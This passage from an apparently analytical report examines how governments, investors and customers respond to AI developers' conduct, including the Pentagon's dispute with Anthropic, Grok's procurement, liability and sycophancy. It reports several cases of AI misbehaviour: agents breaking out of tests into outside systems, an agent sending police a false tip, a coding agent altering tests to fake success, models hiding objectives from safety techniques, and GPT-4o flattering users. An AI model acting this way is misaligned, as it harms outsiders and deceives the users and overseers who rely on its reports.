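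### Why so many people acted at once

The Pentagon dispute gave the public an unusually clear choice. In the same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI signed. The difference may have been smaller than it looked, because Axios reports that the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted. Still, the story was easy to understand, and people who objected to OpenAI's decision could delete its app and install Anthropic's. The July intrusions offered no such contrast once each company had admitted to one.

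People who switched also gave up little. Claude was free to try, and users in the survey by Awan and colleagues had been as satisfied with it as with ChatGPT. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memories from another assistant, which made it easier to start again. A high rank could do little to keep users on ChatGPT when a rival was about as good for everyday tasks.

Even so, most of them stayed, and habit is a likely reason. In the same survey, people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had come to it from another assistant rated it 2.82. Some who stayed will also have approved of the deal or never heard of it.

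The episode cannot show how much a clear choice, a good free rival and an easy way to switch each contributed, because all three were present at once. App data could help separate them. If people stayed with ChatGPT because they lacked a familiar alternative, those who already had Claude or Gemini on their phones should have deleted ChatGPT more often that weekend than those who had neither.

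## Do governments reward or punish conduct when they buy AI?

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to xAI and Anthropic. xAI's Grok had praised Hitler six days earlier. By mid-March 2026, the Pentagon had reportedly allowed Grok into its classified systems. It had also declared Anthropic a risk to national security, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about whether a supplier accepted its terms than about how the supplier's model affected other people. Other governments acted against harmful conduct, but mostly as regulators rather than buyers.

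### xAI's contracts

Google received the same award that day, and OpenAI had received one in June. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that the four awards total $800 million only if the Pentagon exercises every option, so the companies may get much less. The official announcement, in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, gave capability as the reason for the awards, describing all four companies as leading American developers whose technology would help the military build agents. xAI also joined the list of suppliers from which every federal office can buy, according to Fortune (2025).

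Members of Congress objected within days. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) quotes a letter in which Jewish House Democrats called Grok's posts "widespread, repeated, and shockingly detailed" and asked whether Musk could influence the government's version. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren raised concerns about xAI's access to sensitive data and the possibility that Musk had benefited improperly from his time in government. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, from Warren's office, cites reports that officials had not considered xAI for such contracts before March 2025 and that it lacked the usual track record. The advocacy group Public Citizen led a coalition that asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal agencies.

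Fifteen days after Warren's letter, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the whole government, announced that any agency could have Grok for $0.42 until March 2027. FedScoop says the agreement followed reported delays after xAI's controversies, so the scandal may have held it up. But xAI also got better terms than its rivals in that its deal, at 18 months, was the longest. Fortune (2025) reported that GSA kept these deals short so that no single model would dominate. If 1,000 organisations had signed up, xAI would have earned only $420, so the deal was valuable mainly as a way to get officials used to Grok.

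The objections resumed after the image scandal of January 2026. *Grok Bot Usage By Defense Department Queried By Senate Democrats* (Clifford, 2026) reports that six senators asked the Pentagon how it planned to use Grok. In March, *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) said the Pentagon had given Grok classified access, reportedly despite concerns at the National Security Agency and elsewhere. All these legislators were in the minority party, so they could ask questions but not block a contract.

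### Why the Pentagon cut off Anthropic

Anthropic had a longer record with the government than xAI. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months before granting it Top Secret clearance. Anthropic's terms had banned the two disputed uses throughout.

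In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance by AI. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told the company's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to the military, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

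Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Civilian agencies complied at once, apparently without assessing the risk themselves. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", "per POTUS".

The lost award was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of early 2026. The order to contractors threatened far more, and Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients. Many private customers stayed, however. Holland & Knight's *Anthropic, Supply Chain Risk and the Future of AI in Federal Contracting* (2026) advised contractors that businesses were still using Anthropic's products despite the designation, but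 warned that a contractor that wrongly certified its compliance could face a fraud claim.

The Pentagon's official reasons come from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, leaving the military with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". As evidence of hostility, he cited the company's statements to the press, its insistence on its terms, and an executive's question about Claude's use in a military operation.

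### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found no dispute that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, but Lin concluded that this distrust came from the company's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects.

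The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had also written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Lin struck down the designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing its orders, according to Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026).

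The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the argument over a military operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

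Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said there was no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The courts disagree partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it. A supplier that openly limits what its model will do fits the second description more easily than the first. But the courts also interpreted the same events differently, with one seeing punishment for criticism and the other seeing a failed negotiation.

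Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, so a developer that refuses a customer's terms can always lose that customer's business. It is harder to say whether the government may also turn other customers against the developer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

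Together, the rulings allow Anthropic to sell to civilian agencies and to contractors for their other work, but not for use in the Pentagon's own systems. On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it probably would. The court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

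Claude's capability did not prevent the designation, but it may have kept officials interested in Anthropic. Lin temporarily blocked the government's orders on 26 March, which left agencies free to return. News reports in April, which Lin cited, indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. However, Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reports that the Pentagon upheld the designation again in June.

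### Blocks on Grok and bans on DeepSeek

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 over its non-consensual sexualised images. Both restored access within about a month, after X promised or introduced safeguards. NBC News reports that in February a European data privacy regulator opened an investigation into X over the images, and that Musk called a similar move by Paris prosecutors "a political attack". France had already begun an inquiry after further antisemitic comments from Grok in November.

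These governments were protecting their citizens from third-party harm and had no contract with xAI to cancel. The blocks show how a government can reward good conduct, because xAI could regain two national markets by fixing the problem.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and its app became the most downloaded in the United States. Within about two weeks, Taiwan, Australia and Texas had banned DeepSeek from government devices. Taiwan cited the risk that data would leak to China, and Texas cited the Chinese Communist Party. Australia said it acted because of the security risk, not the country involved. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the service for the public because it found the company's answers about personal data insufficient.

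Only Italy was clearly responding to something DeepSeek had done. Governments that banned it from official devices were mostly worried about what the company might do, or what Beijing might make it do. DeepSeek's high rank did not protect it and probably sped up the bans by attracting users, since officials have little reason to ban an app their staff don't use.

### What were the governments responding to?

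| Decision | Stated reason | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and GSA buy Grok | access to advanced models | a wish for several suppliers; Musk's political ties |
| Pentagon excludes Anthropic | doubt that Claude would work when needed | anger at public criticism |
| Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | harm to the people in the images | public pressure |
| Taiwan, Australia and Texas ban DeepSeek from official devices | data security | rivalry with China |

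Capability was the stated reason only for the purchases of Grok. It probably influenced the Pentagon's awards, which went only to companies with models at or near the top. But it cannot explain why the Pentagon treated xAI and Anthropic differently in 2026, since Claude was at least as capable as Grok. Hegseth gave a better explanation at the February meeting, when he said other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the military.

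The effect of politics is harder to separate out. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Musk had worked in Trump's administration. But Musk and Trump had fallen out publicly a month before xAI's award, so simple favouritism does not explain the award well. A better test would be a case in which a developer on good terms with the administration refused the same two uses, or one of its critics accepted them.

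The American cases give mixed evidence for the shield effect. xAI kept its government business through two scandals, as the hypothesis predicts for a developer near the top. Anthropic ranked higher but lost much of its government business, though over a refusal that much of the public admired. A high rank may make a government more willing to overlook harm to outsiders without making it more willing to accept limits on itself.

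### Can a public buyer count incidents against a bidder?

American law requires federal agencies to buy from "responsible" companies, which must, among other things, have a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. An agency can also bar a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, for conduct that shows a serious lack of business integrity. The agency must first give the company notice and a chance to respond. Lin observed that the supply-chain law Hegseth used in the California case does not contain these standard procedures.

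A newer rule, Trump's executive order on "woke AI", covers the models themselves. Issued nine days after xAI's award, it tells agencies to buy language models only if they are truthful and ideologically neutral. If a supplier breaks these terms and the agency cancels the contract, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the model. An agency could have cited Grok's record when GSA offered the model two months later. But the order left agencies considerable discretion, and GSA went ahead.

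In the European Union, the 2014 procurement directive lets a public buyer exclude a bidder for "grave professional misconduct" that makes its integrity questionable. The buyer needs suitable evidence but not a criminal conviction. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the phrase normally refers to conduct involving wrongful intent or fairly serious negligence. A bidder can avoid exclusion by showing that it has paid for the damage, cooperated with investigators and changed its practices.

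Under that test, the break-ins of July 2026 would probably not be enough on their own. A buyer would have to show that OpenAI or Anthropic had been seriously negligent, and both companies could cite their investigations and new safeguards. Deliberate deception, such as advertising a score that belongs to a different model, would be easier to count against a bidder.

European buyers can also award points for how well an offer meets their needs, provided the criteria relate to the contract. A ministry buying a coding agent could test whether each model stays within its permissions and give more points to those that do, but it could not deduct points just because it disliked a developer's politics.

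## When do investors punish misconduct?

Investors punish a company hard when its misconduct gives customers or shareholders a reason to distrust it. When the misconduct harms outsiders instead, the company's market value tends to fall only by about what the law makes it pay. Both findings come from research on other industries. Nobody could use share prices to test them on the July 2026 intrusions, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time.

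### Measuring a loss from share prices

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so it can react within minutes to news that may take years to affect sales. Economists use this in an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of the news with the return that the whole market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift, and β is how strongly it usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from trading before the event. They then add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case the news leaked early or investors needed time to understand it.

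Suppose a company's shares fall 5% on a day when the market falls 1%. If α is close to zero and β is 1.2, the expected fall is about 1.2%, so the abnormal return is about −3.8%. If the next day's abnormal return is −0.7%, the two-day total is about −4.5%, or a loss of about $4.5 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

Part of this loss is money the company will have to pay out. The rest is the reputational penalty, the loss it suffers because others deal with it less or on worse terms. If investors expect $0.5 billion in fines, $0.8 billion in damages and $0.2 billion in repair costs, then

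reputational penalty = 4.5 − 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.2 = $3 billion

The remainder also includes anything the researchers did not subtract, such as the cost of stricter future rules. Share prices move only on surprises, so if investors already expected a company to behave badly, its shares may barely react to proof that it did.

### Cheated customers and polluted neighbours

Karpoff and Lott (1993), in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, studied 132 cases of alleged or proven corporate fraud. Fines and other court-imposed costs accounted for only about 6.5% of shareholders' losses. Karpoff and Lott attributed most of the rest to damaged reputation.

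*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 firms that American regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. The firms lost 38% of their market value on average when the news came out. Part of that loss was a correction, because the false accounts had inflated the share price. For every dollar of inflated value, the firms lost that dollar and another $3.08. About $0.36 of the additional loss was legal penalties, and $2.71, about 7.5 times as much, was lost reputation.

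Pollution had a very different effect. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied 478 violations by American companies. The companies lost market value, but the loss was about as large as their legal penalties, which left little or no reputational loss.

The likely explanation is that a reputational penalty comes from people who do business with the firm. Customers who learn that a supplier cheats will pay less, check its work more closely or leave, and lenders will charge it higher interest. People who live beside a polluting factory often buy nothing from it, so they have no business to withdraw, and the factory's customers still get the product they paid for.

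If AI developers follow the same pattern, a developer whose agents break into a stranger's systems should lose roughly what the law makes it pay, whatever its rank. That would explain, without a shield effect, why no visible exodus followed the July intrusions. Meta's Llama 4 score misled the people choosing the product, so it should have damaged Meta's reputation more than a comparable harm to outsiders would have.

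The comparison with pollution is imperfect, however. A steel buyer learns nothing about the steel's quality from a spill at the mill, but a company that runs a developer's agents on its own servers can learn something about those agents from a break-in elsewhere. Customers who do would react partly as if the harm had been aimed at them.

### Boeing, Avandia, Volkswagen and Cruise

An appendix by Dave and colleagues collects four cases in which a serious incident changed a company's place in its market:

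| Case | Who suffered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, after crashes in 2018 and 2019 | passengers and crews | the 737's share of deliveries, counting only it and the rival Airbus A320 family, fell from 48% in 2018 to 9% in 2020 and was 31% in 2024 |
| Avandia, a diabetes drug linked to heart attacks in 2007 | patients | its share of prescriptions for its class of drug in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, fell from 56% to 19% in the Northeast and from 49% to 23% in the Midwest |
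| Volkswagen, caught cheating on emissions tests in 2015 | car buyers and people breathing the fumes | other German carmakers also lost American sales |
| Cruise, whose driverless car dragged a pedestrian in 2023 | a pedestrian | California suspended its permits, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding its robotaxis |

Boeing's 737 deliveries fell from 580 in 2018 to 265 in 2024, apparently because of supply problems rather than severe punishment by customers. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for much of 2019 and 2020, and Boeing then struggled to build enough planes. Airbus did not make up the shortfall, as its deliveries also fell slightly over the same period, from 626 to 602. An airline that wanted to switch would have had to join a long queue at Airbus, so new orders would be a better measure of trust than deliveries.

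Avandia is a clearer case of buyers leaving. The drug stayed on sale with a stronger warning, but the risk fell on the patients taking it, and they could switch to a close substitute, pioglitazone, with little more than a new prescription. Use of pioglitazone rose. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its agents damaged customers' own files and a rival's model did the work equally well.

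Volkswagen's cheating hurt uninvolved carmakers. Dave and colleagues cite an estimate that the other German makers lost the equivalent of 34.6% of their annual American sales because the reputation of German cars suffered. They regained some of this from drivers who avoided Volkswagen, leaving a net loss of 23.5%. If the damage from AI incidents spreads in the same way, comparing a guilty developer with its rivals would understate the harm, because the rivals would have lost sales too.

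Cruise shows that harm to an outsider can end a business when a regulator has the power to stop it from operating. Public disapproval alone might have done it much less damage. Cruise also made matters worse by leaving the dragging out of its report to federal regulators, as it admitted.

### Do well-regarded companies lose more?

*The liability of good reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006), a study of car recalls in the United States, found that well-regarded carmakers suffered larger market penalties after recalls than less admired ones. Buyers who expect few defects have more reason to change their minds when they find one. The shield effect predicts the opposite, that a strong reputation for ability reduces the loss.

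The recall evidence is some of the best evidence from outside AI against the shield effect, but it concerns defects in a product that customers had bought. A recall contradicts the reputation for quality that attracted those customers, whereas a break-in by a capable AI agent does not contradict its developer's reputation for capability. The closest AI equivalent would be a top-ranked coding model that turns out to introduce serious bugs into its customers' software.

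The finding may apply more directly to a developer with a reputation for safety. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic tries to win business customers by stressing its concern for safety. Because an intrusion by its models contradicts that message, Anthropic could have more to lose from a conduct incident than a rival with the same rank that had promised less.

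### Alphabet's $100 billion fall

The best-known share-price reaction to an AI mistake came on 8 February 2023, after Google's new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error about a space telescope in a promotional video. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *RealHarm* that the error contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet.

Alphabet's shares closed down about 7.7% that day, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell about 1.1%. With a β of 1.1, Alphabet's expected fall was 1.2%, so its abnormal return was about −6.5%. By this estimate, roughly $84 billion of the $100 billion loss was due to news about Alphabet.

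Even that figure reflects more than the error. Microsoft had presented an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before, and Google held its own launch event on the day of the fall. Investors had reason to worry that Google was falling behind in search, which earned most of its money. The wrong answer about a telescope harmed almost nobody, so investors were punishing Google's apparent weakness.

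Large financial losses from AI mistakes seem to be rare. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and analysed those in which a chatbot's conversation had harmed the organisation running it. The main harm was financial loss in only two cases and damage to reputation in almost 90%. But they classified incidents partly by how widely the press covered them and did not measure lost sales, so the reputational damage they report is not the same as the reputational penalty that an event study estimates. In 69% of the incidents, the organisation did not change how it ran the system.

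Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, is a more recent example of a scandal at a listed company. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that its shares fell 4.3% on 9 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal over his personal relationships. The investment bank Raymond James kept its highest rating because Huang's conduct did not change the business, while Oppenheimer downgraded the shares and saw "no obvious successor". Some investors were therefore probably reacting more to the loss of a capable leader than to his conduct.

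Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026) studied share prices after AI incidents more systematically and found smaller reactions when companies had already disclosed the AI risks involved. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cite the result in *Whose Risks Count?* Investors may have allowed for those risks in advance, or companies that disclose more may be better at handling incidents. A small fall after an incident therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investors are indifferent, since they may have expected something like it.

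### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public in November 2026, less than four months after it disclosed its intrusions. It had started the process before the incidents became known, sending regulators a confidential draft of its filing on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026).

Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that the company increased the size of the offering. The price of $83 a share was above the range Anthropic had announced and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic had reserved up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the record $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic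 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97, a gain of 17% on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic had sold about 980 million shares. At the closing price it would have raised nearly $14 billion more:

980 million × ($97 − $83) ≈ $13.7 billion

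The intrusions, the dispute with the Pentagon and the open investigations clearly did not keep investors away. But the sale can't show whether these problems lowered the price. An event study needs a share price from before the event, and Anthropic had none. The shares also traded as high as $114.99 on the first day, 39% above the offer price. If investors disagreed that much about the company's value, a discount of 5% or 10% for its conduct would be impossible to detect.

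The sale also cannot isolate the effect of Anthropic's high rank. Investors were buying a share of its future profits, and its fast-growing revenue would have attracted them whether or not its models ranked first. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can run a better test by measuring how its share price changes after its next incident.

### What Anthropic told investors

Ortutay reports that Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages of its October prospectus, or about 28%, to describe risks. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%. The length is weak evidence of either danger or honesty, because clear warnings make a company harder to sue later.

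Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any developer's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Other German carmakers suffered in this way after Volkswagen's cheating. If investors believe the warning, owning shares in one developer gives them a reason to care about safety at its rivals.

According to Nolan, Anthropic also said in the prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. Investors cannot accurately price the risk of misconduct if the developer itself finds that risk hard to assess.

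The legal risk is also uncertain. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that customers and users could bring claims over what its agents do. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* notes that the law does not yet settle who would be responsible or how far a contract could protect the company.

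### The harms that filings leave out

Companies listed in the US must disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so they have to report harm to outsiders only if it could also hurt the company. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how this works for AI by matching 9,001 recorded incidents to 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk and checked samples by hand.

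For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In 1,049 of these (55%), no company involved had disclosed that type of risk beforehand. A company later disclosed it in only 99 of those cases, leaving 950 in which none ever did.

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. Incidents that harmed society as a whole went undisclosed 78% of the time, compared with 41% of those that harmed particular people or organisations. Society as a whole cannot sue or stop buying, as a person or company can.

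Fraud shows that legal responsibility matters even when the victims are easy to identify. Companies left the relevant risk out of their filings in 42% of fraud cases, many of which involved criminals using a company's system to run scams. The victims lost the money, and American law largely shields online platforms from responsibility for what others post.

These results fit the research on pollution, because both suggest that investors notice harm to outsiders mainly when somebody can make the company pay. But the disclosure study does not measure what the incidents cost. An omission could mean the incident cost the company nothing, that it was too small to matter to a company as large as Alphabet, or that the company failed to mention a real risk. The sample also excludes companies without listed shares, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

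Disclosure has improved for some risks. The share of incidents of a type that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, that share hardly changed and was still 96% from 2024 onwards. Companies reported the specific incident in fewer than 2% of cases.

### The case for strict liability

If customers and investors do little about harm to outsiders, the law has to give developers a financial reason to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million a year and prevents $5 million of damage to strangers. The developer saves $2 million by omitting the safeguard if it never pays for the damage, but saves $3 million by installing it if it has to pay for all of the damage.

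Under ordinary negligence law, victims usually have to prove that the developer was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay for any injuries it causes, whatever precautions the owner took.

Strict liability suits AI in one important respect, because it leaves the developer, which knows most about its models, to judge which precautions are reasonable. A court may not know, and an outsider whose systems an agent has damaged cannot see how the developer trained or monitored the agent. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, since even a careful test can go wrong.

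Support for the idea grew in October 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn reports that the White House then ordered leading developers to disclose such incidents and help anyone affected. Courts award damages for harm, so a developer can have many near misses and owe nothing. Strict liability would have done little in these two cases, because the applications never went through and the police system marked the tip as spam.

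### The case against it

Strict liability might fail to prevent the worst accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it has. For example, a developer worth $50 billion might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $1 billion a year, but the developer could lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss would be $50 million a year, or 5% of the expected damage.

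Kahn also warns that the rule could hold back open-source AI. A developer that gives its model away cannot control what people do with it and earns little from them to cover claims. The rule could also lead developers to compete with their own customers. If they had to pay for whatever a customer's agents did, they might prefer to offer the finished service themselves and control how the agents behaved.

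Strict liability could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. *OpenAI escaped and hacked just days ago* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing 141,006 test sessions, and that two of the three victims had not noticed anything. Under this rule, a search like that would mainly produce claims against the company that ran it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by penalizing concealed incidents much more heavily than disclosed ones.

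Fines avoid some of these difficulties, because a regulator does not need a victim who can prove a loss. Allmendinger and colleagues point to Britain's online safety regulator, which can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But a fine works only if the regulator learns of the incident and has rules that cover it.

### Could insurers reward good conduct?

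Insurance could make developers pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5% chance each year of facing a $2 billion claim, and a careless one has a 2% chance. Their expected claims are $10 million and $40 million a year. An insurer that could tell the two apart would charge the careful developer about $30 million less, regardless of how their models ranked. It could also refuse to cover a developer that did not isolate its test systems properly.

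Insurers are not yet well placed to do this. Sellers says they were already nervous about AI and cyberattacks before the July intrusions. They have few past claims to base prices on. Many losses could also occur at once, because thousands of companies may be running the same faulty model, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could pay for a catastrophic accident. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve conduct where the possible damage is large but limited, such as a break-in at another company. Even then, a developer has little reason to buy insurance unless it can be held liable for the damage.

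## Does the market pay for aligned behaviour?

Customers have good reason to pay for a model that follows instructions and admits its failures. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, and many people prefer a model that flatters them to one that corrects them. Some aligned behaviours can therefore increase a developer's sales, while others can reduce them.

| Behaviour | Who gains | Likely effect on sales |
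|---|---|---|
| following instructions and reporting failures honestly | the customer | positive, if the customer notices |
| disagreeing with a user who is wrong | the user, though often only later | negative at first |
| refusing to help with attacks | the people a criminal would have harmed | negative when a legitimate customer gets a refusal |
| staying inside a test environment | outside organisations | close to none |

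### Paying for honest work

A coding agent that cannot fix a bug can admit it, or it can alter the test so that the broken code passes and then report success. Hidden failures cost the customer more, because nobody knows to look for them. Suppose two agents each complete 80 tasks out of 100, each success is worth $20, and each hidden failure costs $100 to find and repair later. The first agent admits all 20 of its failures, and the second hides 10 of them:

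honest agent: 80 × $20 = $1,600

dishonest agent: 80 × $20 − 10 × $100 = $600

A customer who knew this would pay up to $10 more per task for the honest agent, although both agents would get the same score on a benchmark that counts only completed tasks.

The evidence that customers pay for honesty is indirect. Honest reporting may be one reason why developers in Fradkin's data preferred Claude to a cheaper, higher-scoring Gemini model, but habit or Google's limits on access to Gemini could also explain it. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* says businesses were starting to work out which models suited which tasks. Customers who compare models this way have a chance to notice when one fakes results, but payment records can't show whether they switched for that reason. Testing this would require offering buyers two agents that complete the same number of tasks and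 differ only in how they report the tasks they don't complete.

### Do users prefer flattery?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when an honest answer would help them more. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

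OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. A small group of users tried the model before release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

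OpenAI's trial was a small market test, and the worse-behaved model passed it. The company changed its mind after two days of monitoring early usage and feedback, so some users evidently objected. But its account gives no figures for cancellations or lost usage, so it doesn't show that flattery drove people away.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please its users. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the share of users who returned each day and each week had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That autumn, OpenAI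 added stricter safeguards to GPT-5 but also brought back a warmer tone.

Experiments confirm that many people like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled AI systems: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When the researchers asked which system they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those people were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging system were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

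The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. People who talked to the flattering system found their conversations more helpful than people who talked to the neutral one did, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Few users would trace such a small change to a chatbot, so it is unlikely to make them cancel.

Participants in the trial talked to the system on a fixed schedule, so the trial can't show who would have come back by choice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which users rated flattering answers as higher in quality and said they were more willing to use the system again. But people may not do what they say, and a developer earns money only if they return or pay.

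More flattery does not always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions and measured both its behaviour and people's opinions of it. Three of the four versions differed as follows:

| Version | Agreed with users' stated views | Accuracy after users pushed back | Users' satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% | lower than for every other version |
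| no special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% | no clear difference from the flattering versions |
| told to flatter strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% | no clear difference from the ordinary version |

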